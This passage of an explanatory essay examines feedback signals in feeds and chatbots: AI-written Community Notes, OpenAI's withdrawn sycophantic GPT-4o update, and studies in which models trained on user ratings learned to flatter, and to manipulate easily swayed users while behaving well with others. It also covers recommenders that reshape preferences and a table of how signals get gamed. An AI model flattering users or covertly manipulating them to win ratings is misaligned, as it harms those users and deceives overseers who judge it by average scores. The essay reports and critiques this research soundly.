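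In principle, more persuasive writing could make publication weaker evidence that a note is accurate. In the earlier example, X publishes 26% of accurate notes and 3% of inaccurate ones. If half of all proposed notes are accurate, a published note has a 90% chance of being accurate. Suppose smoother wording raises the two rates to 39% and 9%. The number of accurate notes published rises by half, but the chance that a published note is accurate falls to 81%. If AI writers also make fewer mistakes, so that 80% of proposed notes are accurate, the chance rises to about 95%. We can't distinguish these two cases using approval data alone, because approval rises in both.

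Needing approval from people who disagree offers some protection, because a writer can't get it by flattering one side, and an invented source will usually annoy someone who clicks on it. But this doesn't protect against false claims that nobody on either side thinks to check. Such mistakes by the Community Writer could spread widely, since it now writes over half of the notes that appear. In June, 42% of posts with a published note had notes only from AI. Miller and colleagues read this as a sign that people saw the AI's note and were satisfied, but some may instead have stopped trying to compete with a system that usually writes a note first.

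A model may learn more from written objections than from votes. In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, in which a language model drafts a note and revises it as contributors send suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,146 versions of such notes. The model most often adopted suggestions that corrected facts or added context, and rarely adopted subjective judgements about whether a post deserved a note. Scores rose most when a suggestion challenged the draft's main claim. However, this finding rests on 285 revisions, and the scores again measure approval. Fewer collaborative notes reached the public than notes by people or AI alone, mainly because too few people took part.

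### A chatbot trained on thumbs-up

Training an AI system on users' approval may make it flatter them. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people and encouraged their doubts and impulses. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

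Training of this kind scores each answer much as a feed scores a post, by adding up several signals. As an invented example, suppose someone asks about a poor business plan, and the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. Users would give a thumbs-up to 40% of the frank answers and 90% of the flattering ones. If the company gives thumbs-up a weight of w, the total scores are 0.8 + 0.4w and 0.6 + 0.9w, so the flattering answer scores higher once w passes 0.4. This can happen even when users rate answers honestly, because people like agreement.

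OpenAI's usual tests didn't catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later called that the wrong decision. A platform that adds survey answers to its ranking formula and then judges the change by survey answers can miss problems in the same way.

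Chatbots differ from feeds in some ways that weaken the comparison. A feed can only choose among existing posts, while a chatbot composes its answer for one person, often about that person's own ideas, so it has more room to flatter. Thumbs ratings come from users who choose to give them, whereas platforms survey randomly chosen users. Flattery in a chatbot is also easier to notice. People could read GPT-4o's gushing replies and post them online, but someone scrolling through a feed can't see which posts the ranking formula held back.

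Later research suggests that other failures may be harder to notice than GPT-4o's. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. When only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Average ratings would barely reflect this manipulation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues ran experiments with real people. Participants who discussed personal conflicts with a flattering model became surer that they were in the right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated its answers as better and trusted it more. Optimising for their ratings would therefore have favoured the model that served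 them worse.

### Systems that change what people want

Survey ranking assumes that people's preferences exist before the platform asks about them. It may be easier for a system that learns over months to change those preferences than to satisfy them. Suppose a viewer, Tomas, would always say that 60% of pottery videos were worth his time. He would at first say the same of only 40% of videos about celebrity feuds, but each week of watching them raises that figure by ten percentage points, up to 90%.

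A system that optimises only for Tomas's next survey answer shows him pottery. At one video a week, the expected total is six favourable answers over ten weeks. A system that optimises for the ten-week total shows him feuds instead. The expected number of favourable answers is 3.9 in the first six weeks, while his taste is changing, and 3.6 in the last four, for a total of 7.5. The two choices tie at five weeks, so any longer planning period favours feuds. Tomas answers every survey honestly, and his rate of favourable answers about feuds rises from 40% to 90%, compared with 60% for pottery.

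The survey doesn't show whether this was bad for him. People acquire a taste for jazz in the same way and are glad of it. Micah Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose comparing the change with what would have happened without the system's influence. They trained a model on records of past recommendations to predict how a recommender would change users' preferences before it was deployed. They penalised recommenders that moved preferences outside a range the designers considered safe. In their experiments, the penalised recommenders avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement.

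All of those experiments used simulated users, whose tastes changed according to rules the researchers wrote. The method also needs a neutral baseline, and it's unclear what that would be, because every feed influences its readers, even a chronological one. A strict penalty might stop the feuds from taking over but also stop Tomas from discovering jazz.

Since then, experiments with real people have shown that a feed can change what they choose later. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues describe a seven-week experiment on X in 2023. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions on some issues. They also began to follow conservative activists, and kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect. Earlier rankings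 may therefore have influenced whom people follow, which matters for studies that treat those follows as a guide to what people want, as Epstein and colleagues' study of X partly does.

Other evidence points to smaller effects. Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site resembling YouTube and found that slanted recommendations had little influence on participants' policy views, at least in the short term. Neither study tested whether a recommender had learned to shift people's tastes because that made them easier to please. No public study seems to have shown this on a real platform.

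Pressure to change people's tastes seems unlikely to start with most survey-trained terms. Kuaishou's and Meta's models predict a person's answer about one video, and changing the person does not improve the results of a model that only considers the next answer. The pressure is more likely to come from systems trained to maximise return visits, or from the way companies choose between formulas. If a company tests ten formulas for six months and keeps the one with the best survey answers at the end, it may pick one that changed people's tastes, even though no engineer intended this and no model was trained to do it.

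### What each signal costs to game

| Signal | What it takes to game it | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and viewing time | Fake accounts, or a more tempting headline | Fraud checks for fake accounts; falling retention, over months, for clickbait |
| Predicted survey answers | Posts that leave real viewers feeling satisfied | A different question asked later, or users who drift away |
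| Cross-group approval of notes | A committed group to hide a note; support that appears to cross the divide to publish one | Public ratings, within days, if somebody looks |
| Values that a model reads in a post | Rewording the post | Complaints from users, or regular checks by people |
| Thumbs-up for a chatbot | Nothing deliberate, because training can do it | Users sharing odd replies, within days |

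Clicks are the easiest signal to fake. Survey answers are harder to fake because the platform decides whom to ask, so a group can't volunteer praise for its own post, and very few views produce an answer. Publishers would have to win over actual viewers, perhaps by adding fifteen seconds of driving advice to the end of a road-rage clip. That takes more effort than writing a clickbait headline, but it is also harder to detect, because the average survey answer improves even as the answers become a worse measure of what viewers value.

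Faking cross-group approval for a note is harder than withholding it. A note stays hidden unless enough people on both sides support it, so opponents only have to keep support below that threshold. Gaming is also easiest to detect with this signal, at least on X, which releases its ratings after 48 hours. Even so, Indicator's analysis of the UK election appeared more than a year after the vote. Outsiders couldn't have done the same analysis on Meta's apps, because Meta publishes too little data.

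Explicit values have an unusual advantage because each person's settings affect only their own feed, so nobody gains much by tampering with another user's sliders. The weak point is the language model that reads the posts, because an author can easily have another language model reword a post to sound caring. Researchers have tested these feeds only on posts whose authors didn't know about the scoring, so there is no evidence yet of how quickly the ratings would become unreliable if authors adapted to it.

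A platform could detect gaming sooner if it kept one good measure out of the formula. It might rank videos by the answers people give straight after watching, then survey a small random group the next morning and not use those later answers to rank videos or choose between formulas. If the immediate answers rose while the next-morning ones fell, the ranking signal would be failing. The check would stop working as soon as the platform optimised for it too, so the platform could never use its best information about users to improve the feed directly.
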